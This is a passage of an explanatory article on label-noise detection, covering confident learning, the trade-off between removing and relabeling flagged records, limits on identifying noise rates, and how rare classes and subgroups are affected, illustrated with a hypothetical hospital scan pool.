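| Food-101, random flips | 39.8% | 43.4% | 0.80 |
| Food-101N, web labels | 19.2% | 19.8% | 0.46 |

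The rise from 51% to 85% doesn't mean that confident learning improved by that much, because the noise rates were also higher in the 2026 settings. They ran from 5% to 60%, while the 2021 datasets had confirmed or estimated rates between 0.15% and about 10%. On the milder CIFAR-10 labels, the 2026 precision was 92%. With the same recall and false-flag rate, precision would fall to about 40% on a set with 0.54% wrong labels, the confirmed rate in the 2021 CIFAR-10 test images. The crowd confirmed 20% of the flags on those images. The lower noise rate accounts for most of the gap between 92% and 20%, and the weaker 2021 model and the different standard of truth may account for the rest.

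*Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* found similar trouble with web labels on a larger version of Food-101N. When the researchers flagged as many photos as had wrong labels, between 44% and 66% of the flags from confident learning's rules were false, depending on the rule. Even the best score in the benchmark produced 33% false flags. One possible reason is that a web search can return photos that belong to none of the 101 dishes, while confident learning looks for a better label only among those dishes.

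Systematic confusion between classes also lowers precision. When Li and colleagues moved labels only to a similar class, precision was 0.77 on CIFAR-10 and 0.56 on CIFAR-100. The estimated error rate on CIFAR-100 was also too high, at 47.4% compared with a true rate of 39.9%. Two-class scans would be closer to this case than to random label flips among many classes.

On CIFAR-100 with no added label errors, confident learning flagged 4.6% of the images. Li and colleagues treat the original labels as clean, which would make every flag false. That is probably too harsh, since the crowd workers in 2021 rejected 5.85% of the labels in the CIFAR-100 test set. But the hospitals could not tell whether a flag rate of 4.6% came from hundreds of wrong labels or from a model that performed poorly on some scans.

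### Training without the flagged records

A list with many false flags may still be worth acting on. Removing a share $r$ of the records with precision $P$ leaves a noise rate of

$$\frac{\rho - rP}{1-r}$$

This is lower than $\rho$ whenever the precision is higher than the noise rate, which only requires the detector to do better than chance. Removing the flagged records also discards any that were correctly labeled, so experiments are needed to tell whether the removal helps the model.

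Li and colleagues trained a network on all the records, removed the flagged ones and trained it again with the same settings. They did this with confident learning's flags and, separately, with those of their own label-swap audit. As a control, they removed random records, as many as the audit had flagged. The table gives accuracy on the test images, in percent:

| Labels | Share removed by confident learning | Wrong among those removed | All records kept | Random records removed | Confident learning's flags removed |
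|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, milder human | 6.3 | 91.4 | 94.6 | 94.7 | 97.0 |
| CIFAR-10, worst human | 35.0 | 93.1 | 72.1 | 73.0 | 90.5 |
| CIFAR-10, 60% random flips | 56.4 | 97.1 | 48.1 | 49.9 | 94.0 |
| CIFAR-100, human | 33.6 | 84.2 | 68.9 | 68.9 | 78.9 |
| Food-101N, web | 19.6 | 44.7 | 80.3 | 79.9 | 82.3 |

Across all 11 settings, removing the records that confident learning flagged raised mean accuracy from 77.3% to 90.3%. Removing those the audit flagged gave 90.2%, and removing those with the highest final loss gave 85.8%. Random removal changed accuracy by less than two points in every setting, so the gains depended on which records were removed. Confident learning often removed more records than the random control, but removing more records at random would probably not help, because random removal doesn't change the noise rate.

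The Food-101N row is the most useful for anyone who can't check flags. More than half of the removed photos were correctly labeled, and the model still gained two points. The training set lost about 13% of its correctly labeled photos, but its noise rate fell from 18.4% to about 12%.

These gains were possible partly because the network had already memorized nearly all the wrong labels. A model whose training stopped earlier would probably gain less. On data without added errors, the label-swap audit removed at most 1.2% of the records and changed accuracy by no more than 0.13 points. Li and colleagues don't report the same test for confident learning, which flags more of the clean records.

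Removing flagged records doesn't always help. In *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction*, Dobles Montalvan, Mohsen and de Weerd (2026) studied 870,514 apps labeled "removed" or "stable" depending on whether they were still in the store at a later date. The model was meant to predict which apps break Google's rules, but these labels are often wrong for that purpose because a developer may withdraw a harmless app, and a spam app may remain because nobody has caught it yet.

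The researchers tried three detectors other than confident learning. One flags apps that are unusual for their label, another flags apps whose nearest neighbors mostly have the other label, and the third flags apps that a classifier would label differently. Removing the flagged apps never improved the model, and the more apps they removed, the worse it became.

The flags did contain some information. Flagged apps appeared as little as 0.43 times as often as expected among apps whose removal two malware scanners supported. All three detectors agreed on 7,598 apps, and a model trained only on the 3,021 of these available for training scored an AUC of 0.25 on the test set, far worse than chance. The labels in that group therefore ran opposite to the general pattern. This is limited evidence of mislabeling, because the detectors picked apps whose labels went against the pattern, and correctly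 labeled exceptions also go against it.

Dobles Montalvan and colleagues offer several reasons for the failure. The apps that all three detectors flagged were less than 1% of the data, too few to matter much, and removing everything on the longer lists threw out useful records. The test labels also had the same errors as the training labels, so a model that had learned to recognize real violations would not score higher for it. The hospitals would have this last problem too, since nobody has verified the labels on their test scans. Li and colleagues could see the benefit of cleaning because they tested their models on labels they could treat as correct.

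### Switching labels is riskier than removing them

Switching turns each false flag into a new error, while removal only loses a good record. For the detector with a recall of 0.9 and a false-flag rate of 0.02, the difference is large:

| Wrong labels at the start, of 10,000 | After removing the flagged scans | After switching their labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (10%) | 100 of 8,920 (1.1%) | 280 of 10,000 (2.8%) |
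| 100 (1%) | 10 of 9,712 (0.1%) | 208 of 10,000 (2.1%) |
| 15 (0.15%) | 1.5 of 9,787 (0.02%) | 201 of 10,000 (2.0%) |

Switching the flagged labels helps with this detector only if more than about 2.2% of all labels are wrong, because only then are more than half of its flags correct. At 1% noise, switching would double the number of errors. Removing the flagged scans lowers the noise rate in every row, but in the last row it discards 200 good scans along with 13 or 14 bad ones.

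Pickler and colleagues assume in their benchmark that a specialist gives every flagged record its true label, but they acknowledge that relabeling in practice can leave errors in place or add new ones. If a detector misses 117 errors and wrongly flags 117 correct labels on two-class scans, such a specialist would leave 117 wrong labels. Automatically switching every flagged label would leave 234, because it would also make the 117 correct labels wrong.

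With more than two classes, the proposed label can be wrong too. Judging by the crowd's answers from 2021, applying every proposal automatically would have spoiled more labels than it clearly fixed in six of the nine datasets with such counts, including ImageNet. The exceptions were QuickDraw, 20news and Amazon Reviews.

Relabeling can work when both the flags and the replacement labels are accurate. In 19 of Li and colleagues' settings, the label-swap audit proposed the true class for a median of 73% of the wrong labels, and usually more than 90% of the labels it flagged were wrong. *A Data-Centric Framework for Detecting and Correcting Corrupted Labels* (2026) describes a method that combines a prediction of the true label with an estimate of how the labels were corrupted. On a set of news articles, its corrections raised a classifier's accuracy from 71.2% to 75.5%, while two earlier correction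 methods reached about 73%. For the Google Play apps, switching the flagged labels helped no more than removing the flagged apps.

If the hospitals know little about their noise rate, removing the flagged records is the safer default. Relabeling them needs good evidence that precision is well above one half, and the hospitals can't get that from the reading.

### Harm that an average hides

The retraining results are averages over whole test sets, and an average can rise while the model gets worse at something important. Suppose the hospitals test a model on 1,000 scans, 20 of which show cancerous tumors that look like cysts. Before cleaning, the model is right about 14 of these 20 unusual tumors and 900 of the other 980 scans. The program then removes the flagged records, including many correctly labeled unusual tumors. After retraining, the model is right about only 6 of the 20 unusual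 tumors but 920 of the other scans. Its accuracy has risen from 91.4% to 92.6%, but it now misses 14 of the unusual tumors instead of 6.

False flags tend to collect on such records. On CIFAR-100 without added errors, Li and colleagues' audit flagged 65% of the images that an early model misclassified and 3.6% of those it got right. The model still has the most to learn from the misclassified images. Removing them would do the most harm where there are few similar records, as in a rare class.

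A detector also misses some kinds of error more often than others. In one set of CIFAR-10 images with labels from single annotators, 62% of the wrong labels were on images that people often got wrong, compared with 10% of the right labels. After training, the audit found 11–18% of the wrong labels on these difficult images and 39% of those on other images. The cleaned data would therefore have fewer errors overall, but a larger share of them would be on the difficult images. For the hospitals, the difficult images could be the borderline scans on which a doctor would most want a second opinion.

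## What noisy labels alone can and cannot reveal

Researchers could measure precision in the experiments above because they had trusted labels to compare with the flags. Without trusted labels, two very different situations can produce the same data.

Suppose 5,000 of the hospitals' 10,000 scans show a lesion with a jagged edge and 5,000 show one with a smooth edge, and nothing else in the scans is informative. The doctors labeled 80% of the jagged lesions and 20% of the smooth ones malignant:

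| | Labeled malignant | Labeled benign |
|---|---|---|
| Jagged | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Smooth | 1,000 | 4,000 |

In the error world, every jagged lesion is malignant and every smooth one is benign, so the doctors got 20% of the labels wrong. In the overlap world, 80% of jagged lesions and 20% of smooth ones are malignant, and every label is right, perhaps because the doctors had biopsy results.

In both worlds, the best possible model gives a jagged lesion a malignant probability of 0.80 and a smooth one 0.20. Of the 5,000 scans labeled malignant, 4,000 have a malignant probability of 0.80 and 1,000 have 0.20, so confident learning sets the malignant threshold at their average, 0.68. The benign threshold is also 0.68. Confident learning flags the 1,000 jagged lesions labeled benign, which exceed the malignant threshold, and the 1,000 smooth lesions labeled malignant, which exceed the benign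 one. These 2,000 flags, covering 20% of the scans, are all correct in the error world and all wrong in the overlap world.

More scans or a better detector wouldn't help tell the two worlds apart, because the scans and recorded labels are the same in both. Retraining without the flagged scans wouldn't help either, because the old and new models would both match the recorded labels of new scans 80% of the time in either world. In the error world, removing the flagged scans leaves a perfectly labeled pool. In the overlap world, it removes every smooth malignant lesion, so the new model treats smooth lesions as always benign, although one in five is cancer.

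### The conditions for finding every error

Northcutt and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, confident learning finds every wrong label and no correct ones, so the overlap world must violate one of those conditions. They assume that each record has one true class and that the noise is class-conditional. Their first theorem also requires ideal probabilities: the model's probability of each label must equal the rate at which the record's true class receives that label. For the hospitals, these rates are still 0.96 for benign scans and 0.91 for malignant ones.

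Under these conditions, the threshold for label $i$ has a closed form:

$$t_i = \sum_j p(\text{label } i \mid \text{true class } j)\; p(\text{true class } j \mid \text{label } i)$$

The threshold for label $i$ is the average of the rates at which the true classes receive that label, weighted by each class's share of the records with that label. In the pool of 8,000 benign and 2,000 malignant scans, 96% of benign scans and 9% of malignant scans are labeled benign, so 97.7% of the scans with that label are truly benign. The benign threshold is 0.977 × 0.96 + 0.023 × 0.09, or 0.94. The malignant threshold is 0.78.

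Theorem 1 adds two conditions on the transition matrix:

- Each class receives its own label at a higher rate than any other class receives that label. The threshold is an average of these rates, so a record always reaches the threshold for its true class.
- Each class receives its own label more often than it receives any other label. With three or more classes, a record can also reach the threshold for a wrong class, and this condition ensures that its true class is still the most probable.

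With two classes, the first condition means that the two error rates add up to less than 1, and the second means that each is below one half. The hospitals' rates of 0.04 and 0.09 satisfy both.

Real models don't produce ideal probabilities, so Northcutt and colleagues relax this requirement in two steps. Their corollary allows the model to distort the probabilities of each class, as long as it multiplies them all by the same factor and adds the same constant. The threshold then shifts in the same way, which is why the model biased toward malignant in the earlier example left the confident joint unchanged. (The paper allows any real factor, but the last step of the proof works only if the factor is positive.)

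The corollary also drops the second condition on the matrix if no record reaches two thresholds. Suppose doctors call 60% of malignant scans benign and 10% of benign scans malignant. An undistorted model gives a malignant scan a 0.60 probability of being benign and a 0.40 probability of being malignant. The malignant threshold lies between 0.10 and 0.40 and the benign one between 0.60 and 0.90, so the scan still counts as malignant. If it is labeled "benign", the off-diagonal rule correctly flags it. Cleanlab then removes the flag because benign is the scan's most probable class, so the guarantee doesn't carry over to the package in this case.

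Theorem 2 allows the error in a class's predicted probability to vary from record to record, but each error must differ from the average error for that probability by less than the distance between the ideal probability and the threshold. This condition comes close to assuming the result, since it means that no prediction ends up on the wrong side of its threshold. The limit is 0.91 − 0.78, or 0.13, for the malignant probability of a malignant scan, but only 0.02 for the benign probability of a benign scan.

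If the average error is zero, a single benign scan with a benign probability of 0.93 violates the theorem's condition. The practical harm is small, because the scan drops out of the confident joint. It would count as malignant only if its malignant probability reached 0.78.

The allowance also shrinks as labels become more accurate. With two equally common classes and an error rate of $\varepsilon$ in each, the allowance for a record's true class is $\varepsilon(1-2\varepsilon)$, which is 0.12 at 20% noise and about 0.01 at 1% noise. If no label is wrong, the ideal threshold is 1 and the theorem allows no error.

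This is why the theorems don't cover the overlap world. All its labels are correct, so an ideal model would have to give every scan's true class a probability of 1. No model can do this from the edge alone, because it must give the same prediction for benign and malignant lesions whose edges look identical.

### What the software can check

The hospitals would need to know whether their data meet these conditions, but the software can check few of them:

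| Condition | What would break it | Can software check it on sealed data? |
|---|---|---|
| Every record has one true class | A lesion that pathologists can't agree on | No |
| Errors depend only on the true class | Doctors miss faint tumors more often than obvious ones | No |
| Each class receives its own label at a higher rate than other classes do | Doctors use the two labels the wrong way around | No, because swapping the classes fits the data equally well |
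| Ideal probabilities, or errors within the allowance | Overlapping classes or a weak model | Only against the recorded labels |
| No record reaches two thresholds | A model that can't predict the labels | Yes |

With two classes, the last condition is easy to meet. It holds whenever scans labeled benign have a higher average benign probability than scans labeled malignant, because the thresholds then add up to more than 1.

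The software can also test some of the conditions jointly. If noise is class-conditional and the probabilities are ideal, every scan of the same true class has the same predicted probabilities, so a chart of the 10,000 malignant probabilities would show only two spikes. Real predictions will almost certainly be spread out, which shows that at least one condition fails but not which one. Even two spikes would not distinguish the error world from the overlap world, because both produce spikes at 0.20 and 0.80.

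### One set of labels, many explanations

Under class-conditional noise, the probability of a recorded label combines two unknowns:

$$p(\text{label } i \mid x) = \sum_j p(\text{label } i \mid \text{true class } j)\; p(\text{true class } j \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the record. The first factor comes from the transition matrix, and the second describes how far the record determines its class. The software can estimate only the left-hand side. The transition matrix is not identifiable here, meaning that different matrices can produce the same data.

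Zhang, Niu and Sugiyama (2021), in *Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization*, point out that at least two explanations fit any noisy dataset. One uses the actual transition matrix, while the other assumes that there is no label noise and that the records' classes are less certain. There can be infinitely many explanations in between. Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2023), in *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning*, give a three-class example in which one record's probabilities of receiving each label are 0.25, 0.45 and 0.30. One transition matrix implies a probability of 0.59 that the record belongs to the second class, and another implies 0.70.

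The jagged and smooth lesions fit many explanations too. These are four of them:

| Explanation | Jagged lesions that are malignant | Labels that are wrong | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The edge determines the class | 100% | 20% | 100% |
| Some overlap, and doctors mislabel 10% of each class | 87.5% | 10% | 44% |
| More overlap, and every label is right | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| The edge misleads the doctors | 50% | 30% | 0% |

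In the last row, half of the lesions with each type of edge are malignant. Doctors correctly label every jagged malignant lesion but call 60% of the jagged benign ones malignant. Likewise, they correctly label every smooth benign lesion but call 60% of the smooth malignant ones benign. The noise is not class-conditional, because doctors often mislabel benign lesions with jagged edges but never those with smooth edges. All 3,000 wrong labels match the edge, so confident learning misses every one of them. The 2,000 labels it flags are the ones doctors got right despite a misleading edge.

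If the noise is class-conditional and correct labels dominate, the labels set an upper limit on the error rates. A scan's probability of being labeled "malignant" can't exceed the rate at which malignant scans receive that label. If some scans have a probability of 0.80, doctors must label at least 80% of malignant scans correctly, so they mislabel at most 20%. The lowest probability, 0.20, likewise limits the error rate for benign scans to 20%. Confident learning's estimate of 20% is therefore the highest noise rate that class-conditional noise allows here.

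The limit depends on accurate probabilities, and Zhang and colleagues warn that neural networks trained on noisy labels tend to be overconfident. If a network's highest malignant probability is 0.99 when it should be 0.91, the apparent limit for malignant scans falls from 9% to 1%. The limit also no longer applies when the noise isn't class-conditional, as in the last row of the table, where 30% of the labels are wrong.

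### Assuming that some records are certain

Most methods for estimating the transition matrix assume that the data contain anchor points, which are records that belong to a given class with a probability of 1. If a scan is certain to show a malignant tumor, the probability that it is labeled "malignant" equals the share of malignant scans that doctors label correctly. If a model estimates this probability at 0.91, then doctors mislabel an estimated 9% of malignant scans.

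*Dual T* (2020) describes this as a widely used way to estimate the matrix. Software usually takes the records with the highest predicted probability for each label as anchor points. In the example, it would choose jagged lesions for malignant and smooth ones for benign, and estimate 20% noise, which is correct in the error world. The overlap world has no anchor points, but the software would choose the same scans and give the same estimate.

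Zhang and colleagues don't need to find the anchor points, but their proof still assumes that they exist. Their method selects the explanation in which the predicted true-class probabilities differ most between records, as measured by total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences). In the error world, a jagged lesion has true-class probabilities of (1, 0) and a smooth one (0, 1), so the distance is 1. In the overlap world, the probabilities are (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8), so the distance is 0.6. The method would therefore select the error world even if the overlap world had produced the data.

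*Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues, 2013) allows the classes to overlap if they are irreducible, meaning that neither class's distribution is a mixture that includes the other's. It shows that exactly one pair of true class distributions meets its conditions, and describes that pair as the result of removing as much noise as possible. In the overlap world, 80% of malignant lesions and 20% of benign ones are jagged, so the malignant lesions look like a mixture of one quarter benign lesions and three quarters purely jagged ones. The overlap world therefore violates irreducibility, and the conditions again select the error world.

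With three or more classes, a weaker assumption can replace anchor points. In *Provably End-to-end Label-noise Learning without Anchor Points*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2021) treat each record's noisy-label probabilities as a point. With three classes, all the points lie inside a triangle whose corners come from the transition matrix. Many triangles could enclose the points, so they look for the smallest. They prove that this recovers the true matrix if the true-class probabilities are "sufficiently scattered", meaning spread widely enough to determine the triangle's sides.

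For example, suppose the hospitals add a third class, "inflamed". For every pair of classes, some scans have a 90% chance of belonging to one and a 10% chance of belonging to the other, and other scans have the reverse. The method can still estimate the matrix even though no scan is certain to belong to any class, because each scan has no chance of belonging to one of the three. In a test on CIFAR-100 in which 45% of labels moved to one other class, the method's relative error in estimating the matrix was about 0.25, compared with about 0.75 for earlier methods.

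The weaker assumption doesn't help when the only classes are benign and malignant scans. The points then lie on a line segment, and we can locate its two ends only if there are records at both, which is the anchor-point assumption.

### Several labels for the same record

Repeated labels can add information that one label per record doesn't contain. Suppose a second doctor independently labels every scan, with the same error rate as the first. In the error world, the two doctors agree on 0.80² + 0.20², or 68%, of the scans. In the overlap world, every label is right, so the doctors always agree.

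Two labels are not enough in general, however. Liu, Cheng and Zhang (2023), in *Identifiability of Label Noise Transition Matrix*, give two explanations that are practically indistinguishable with two labels per record:

| | Explanation 1 | Explanation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the record is malignant | 70% | 80% |
| Malignant records mislabeled | 20% | 24.2% |
| Benign records mislabeled | 20% | 7% |
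| Both labels malignant | 46% | 46% |
| Both labels benign | 22% | 22% |
| Three labels out of three malignant | 36.1% | 34.8% |

There are three unknowns, but two interchangeable labels give only two independent figures, such as the share of records with two malignant labels and the share with two benign ones. A third label gives a third figure.

Liu and colleagues prove that three labels per record are necessary and sufficient under certain conditions. The labels must have the same error rates, be independent once the record and its true class are fixed, and be informative. With two classes, being informative means only that the true class affects the label. With more classes, it means that no class's label probabilities may be a weighted combination of those of the others.

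Nguyen and colleagues find that $2C-1$ labels per example are necessary and sufficient for $C$ classes, which is three for two classes, five for three and 1,999 for 1,000. This differs from the three-label result because Nguyen and colleagues allow one class's label probabilities to be a combination of the others'. Suppose doctors never use the label "inflamed" and split inflamed scans evenly between benign and malignant. If they label 90% of the scans in each of those two classes correctly, the inflamed scans' label probabilities are the average of the other two classes'. The three-label result then doesn't apply, and the hospitals would need five labels per scan. For benign and malignant scans alone, both results require three.

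In either case, swapping the names of the classes still fits the data. Liu and colleagues note that, with two classes, 80% noise is equivalent to 20% noise with the classes reversed. To choose between the two, someone has to assume that doctors are right more often than wrong.

Some methods use similar records in place of repeated labels. *Clusterability as an Alternative to Anchor Points When Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021) compares each record's label with those of its two nearest neighbors. The method treats the three labels as independent labels of one record, so the neighbors must share that record's true class and error rates. Liu and colleagues report that in one test, more than 99% of records had neighbors of the same class when a network trained on correct labels measured the similarity. With weaker networks, the share was around 80%.

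Comparing a record with its neighbors can't distinguish the error world from the overlap world. A jagged lesion's neighbors are also jagged, and the chance that all three labels are malignant is 0.80³, or 51%, in both worlds. The labels differ because of doctors' mistakes in the error world and real differences between the lesions in the overlap world. The method assumes that neighbors share a class, so its noise estimate would be 20% either way. Nguyen and colleagues' practical method has the same problem because it generates the extra labels from each record's neighbors.

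Other kinds of evidence about the same patient can help. Liu and colleagues prove that one label is enough if each record also has at least as many informative features as there are classes, and if the features and the label are all independent of one another given the true class.

For two classes, the features could be the lesion's edge and a blood marker that is more common in cancer patients. In the error world, all jagged lesions are malignant, so the marker would be equally common in jagged lesions labeled malignant and those labeled benign. In the overlap world, it would be more common in the jagged lesions labeled malignant. The enclave could compare the two groups without anyone seeing a record. But the comparison fails if the doctors used the marker when they chose the label, because the marker's frequency would then differ between the groups in both worlds.

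*Multi-Label Noise Transition Matrix Estimation with Label Correlations* (2023) similarly uses relationships between labels when each record has several, for example when a radiologist marks both a tumor and swelling.

### Patients with scans at all three hospitals

The hospitals may already have repeated labels without knowing it. Suppose 600 patients had the same lesion scanned at all three hospitals, and each hospital recorded its own diagnosis. The agreed program could match these patients inside the enclave, for example by an encrypted patient number, and count how often each combination of labels occurs.

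The hospitals probably have different error rates, which Liu and colleagues' three-label theorem doesn't cover. But their proof uses a result by Joseph Kruskal that does, provided all three hospitals' labels are informative and independent given the true class. There are seven unknowns: the share of malignant lesions and two error rates for each hospital. Three labels can form eight combinations, whose shares must add up to 1, so they provide seven independent figures. With only two hospitals, there would be three figures to determine five unknowns.

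Even with enough figures, 600 patients may be too few for precise estimates. In Liu and colleagues' example, the two explanations differ by 1.3 percentage points in how often all three labels are malignant. With 600 patients, chance alone typically moves this share by about two points.

Independence is the hardest condition to meet. If Hospital B's doctors copy the diagnosis from Hospital A's report, the three labels contain only as much information as two. If all three hospitals rely on the same pathology report, their labels will agree even when the report is wrong. Doctors can also make the same mistake without copying, for example when a lesion has a misleading edge. If every doctor makes the same mistake about the same lesions, the three labels always match and the program finds no errors, even if 30% of the labels are wrong.

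The diagnoses must also refer to the same true class, but a benign lesion can become malignant between visits. Patients who go to three hospitals often have lesions that are hard to diagnose. Doctors probably make more mistakes on these 600 patients than on the rest, so error rates estimated from this group would overstate the noise in the full pool.

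## Rare classes and contributors whose data differ

The theorems about confident learning leave out how common each class is, but this matters a great deal in practice because a low error rate in a large class can produce as many wrong labels as a small class has correct ones.

Suppose the hospitals are looking for an uncommon tumor. Of their 10,000 scans, 100 show it ("rare") and 9,900 do not ("common"). Doctors mislabel 1% of each class:

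| | Labeled common | Labeled rare |
|---|---|---|
| Truly common | 9,801 | 99 |
| Truly rare | 1 | 99 |

The overall noise rate is 1%, but half of the 198 scans labeled "rare" are mislabeled, so the reliability of a flag depends on the label. Suppose a detector flags 90% of the wrong labels and 2% of the correct ones in both classes. Its flags on "rare" labels have a precision of 98% (89 wrong labels and 2 correct ones). Its flags on "common" labels have a precision below 1%, because it flags 196 correct labels and there is only one wrong label to find. Real detectors rarely have the same rates in both classes, and they tend to flag far more than 2% of the correct labels in a rare class.

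### What class thresholds repair

An ideal model gives each scan a probability of 0.99 for its true class. The threshold for "common" is then about 0.99, and the threshold for "rare" is (99 × 0.99 + 99 × 0.01)/198, or 0.50. Confident learning finds all 100 errors and flags nothing else.

The low threshold for the rare class protects real tumors from a model that underrates them. Suppose the model gives truly rare scans a rare probability of only 0.40. Plain disagreement would flag all 198 scans labeled rare, since "common" is the most probable class for every one of them, and removing the flagged scans would empty the class. With class thresholds, the rare threshold falls to about 0.21. The 99 correctly labeled tumors still reach it, and their common probability of 0.60 is far below the common threshold, so they get no flag. The 99 wrong "rare" labels still get one. (Confident learning also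 finds the one tumor labeled common, but Cleanlab would drop that flag because "common" is still the scan's most probable class.)

### What thresholds cannot repair

A threshold corrects a bias that affects the whole class, but with only 100 examples, a model may learn to recognize typical tumors and miss unusual ones. Suppose it assigns the rare class a probability of 0.90 for 60 typical tumors and 0.005 for 40 unusual ones, and the one mislabeled tumor is typical. Confident learning then flags all 40 unusual tumors, although their labels are correct, because the model gives them a higher probability of being common than it gives the average common scan.

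This detector is excellent by the usual measures, finding all 100 wrong labels with a precision of 71%. Its false-flag rate is 0.4% over the whole pool but 40% among correctly labeled tumors. Removing the flagged scans brings the noise rate to zero but also leaves no unusual tumors in the training set.

The rare threshold is also an average over few records. In a pool of 1,000 scans with 10 tumors, about 10 common scans would have the label "rare", but chance alone could easily make it 4 or 16. Even with an ideal model, the rare threshold would be 0.71 with 4 such scans and 0.39 with 16. If a less than ideal model gave a mislabeled tumor a rare probability of 0.60, confident learning would miss the error in the first case and catch it in the second. With 10,000 scans, equally likely variation would move the threshold only between about 0.46 and 0.56.

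### Experiments with uneven classes

The clearest per-class results come from medical images. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (Ma, Hou and colleagues, 2025) compared ten training methods, several of which drop suspect records. One of its datasets, DermaMNIST, has about 7,000 training images of skin lesions in seven classes of very different sizes. The researchers replaced about 20% of the labels with wrong ones, using a trained network to choose a plausible wrong class for each image.

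Co-teaching, which trains two networks on each other's low-loss records, kept almost every correctly labeled image of the largest class. Early in training, it discarded every correctly labeled image of two small classes, and its accuracy on those classes was zero. Correctly labeled images in these two classes had higher losses than most of the mislabeled images in the dataset, so ranking all the images together by loss falsely flagged them as errors.

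The researchers then isolated the effect of class size. On a collection of tissue images with nearly equal classes, Co-teaching and another selection method, DISC, beat ordinary training in every class. They repeated the test after thinning out the classes until the largest was 100 times the size of the smallest. These are the average accuracies over the last five epochs, in percent:

| Method | Skin lesions, 20% wrong | Skin lesions, 50% wrong | Uneven tissue classes, 20% wrong |
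|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 80.0 | 55.4 | 82.5 |
| Co-teaching | 73.1 | 65.7 | 87.6 |
| DISC | 79.5 | 68.2 | 88.2 |
| CDR | 82.0 | 57.8 | 87.1 |

In the last column, both selection methods beat ordinary training by more than five points overall but did worse on the small classes. Hospitals that saw only the overall accuracy would conclude that the cleaning had worked. CDR instead keeps every record and limits how much the network can memorize. At 20% noise, it improved every class in both datasets. With half the skin-lesion labels wrong, it was slightly ahead of ordinary training but 8 to 10 points behind the two selection methods.

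Chibane, George and colleagues (2025), in *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples*, traced part of the problem to poorly calibrated probabilities. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match actual frequencies, so that about 80% of the records it gives a 0.8 probability of belonging to a class do belong to it. Across 19 text and tabular datasets, uncalibrated detectors removed records from small classes at a higher rate than records overall. After calibration, the two rates were about equal.

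In one dataset, keyword rules had labeled text messages, about 90% of which were legitimate. Without calibration, the five most suspicious messages were all labeled "spam", and three of those labels were correct. With calibration, the two most suspicious messages were spam that the rules had labeled legitimate.

Calibration would require little data from the hospitals, since a few dozen records were enough to help. But the gains came from records with verified labels, which the hospitals don't have. When the calibration labels were as noisy as the training labels, calibrated detectors did better than uncalibrated ones about as often as they did worse. Chibane and colleagues also used verified labels to decide what share of the records to remove.

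The study also tested a simpler correction, which shifts each class's probabilities according to the class's average self-confidence, which confident learning uses as the class's threshold. This correction did not stop the detectors from removing small classes too fast. The result is only indirect evidence about confident learning, because the study's "CleanLab" detector ranks records by self-confidence alone and does not build the confident joint.

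### Separate rules for each class

Lowering the total number of errors can make a model worse if the remaining errors are in the wrong classes. Li, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, showed this on a version of CIFAR-100 in which the largest class had ten times as many images as the smallest. They trained the same pretrained image model on four versions of the labels:

| Labels | Wrong labels | Accuracy, all classes | Accuracy, smallest classes |
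|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 50% | 79.5% | 78.8% |
| Corrected, same rule for every class | 25% | 76.8% | 77.0% |
| Corrected, stricter rule for small classes | 28% | 80.9% | 80.2% |
| True labels | 0% | 84.8% | 82.9% |

Halving the noise with a single rule lowered accuracy by almost three points. The researchers attribute this to a later training step that gives small classes extra influence, which does harm if their labels are still wrong. Their own method uses the recorded label and two image models, and counts a model's support for a class only if the model ranks that class near the top. The cutoff is stricter for small classes, so weak support for them doesn't count.

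Ma and colleagues also propose class-specific cutoffs. Their method helped on medical datasets with real annotation errors, but it combines the cutoffs with two other changes, so the benefit of the cutoffs alone is unclear.

For the hospitals, the simplest per-class rule would flag the same share of each recorded class. This keeps most of the scans labeled as tumors but finds few errors. A 2% quota would flag 4 of the 198 scans labeled rare and 196 of the 9,802 labeled common, so even a perfect ranking would catch only 5 of the 100 wrong labels. Prune by class instead estimates the number of errors in each class, which should be about 99 for the 198 scans labeled rare. If that estimate is 20 too high, though, the program removes 20 correctly labeled tumor scans, a fifth of them.

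A minimum class size limits how many unusual tumors the program can discard. If it must keep at least 150 scans labeled rare, it can remove no more than 48, and at least 51 of the remaining 150 labels are wrong. The hospitals would have to choose between leaving a third of the rare labels wrong and risking the loss of unusual tumors. The right choice depends on how well the model recognizes those tumors.

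Another weakness of rules based on class size is that the software has only the recorded sizes. *Learning from Imperfect Text Guidance* notes that wrong labels can make a rare class look common. In the example, wrong labels nearly double the tumor's apparent frequency, from 100 scans to 198.

 At high noise rates, *Learning from Imperfect Text Guidance* (2026) adds, mislabeled records and records from rare classes become hard to tell apart.

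### Groups within a class

A large class can contain a small group that the model handles badly, such as patients of one age or scans from one make of scanner. Doctors may also mislabel that group more often. Confident learning assumes that the error rate depends only on the true class, so it uses the same threshold for every group in a class.

*Bias-Aware Mislabeling Detection via Decoupled Confident Learning* (Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky, 2025) drops this assumption by running the whole procedure separately for each group. Its method, DeCoLe, trains a cross-validated model on one group's records, computes the two class thresholds from those records alone, and flags any record whose predicted probability for the other class reaches that class's threshold. Confident learning's guarantee still holds if the error rates depend only on class and group, each rate is below one half, and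 the predicted probabilities are accurate enough.

The researchers first tested DeCoLe on 10,000 artificial records, 30% of them in a minority group. They placed the records so that the best dividing line between the classes ran in nearly perpendicular directions for the two groups. In one setting, 40% of the minority group's positive records had a negative label and 10% of the majority's negative records had a positive label, with a few other errors added. The methods found these shares of the wrong labels:

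| Method | Minority group | Majority group |
|---|---|---|
| DeCoLe | 82% | 76% |
| Confident learning on the pool | 22% | 72% |
| Co-teaching on the pool | 23% | 71% |
| Random flags | 14% | 14% |

After DeCoLe, about 10% of the minority group's unflagged labels were wrong, compared with 34% after pooled confident learning. DeCoLe also did better when both groups had the same error rates, so much of the gain probably comes from using a separate model for each group. The pooled model was limited to one straight line for two groups that needed different ones. A more flexible pooled model might narrow the gap.

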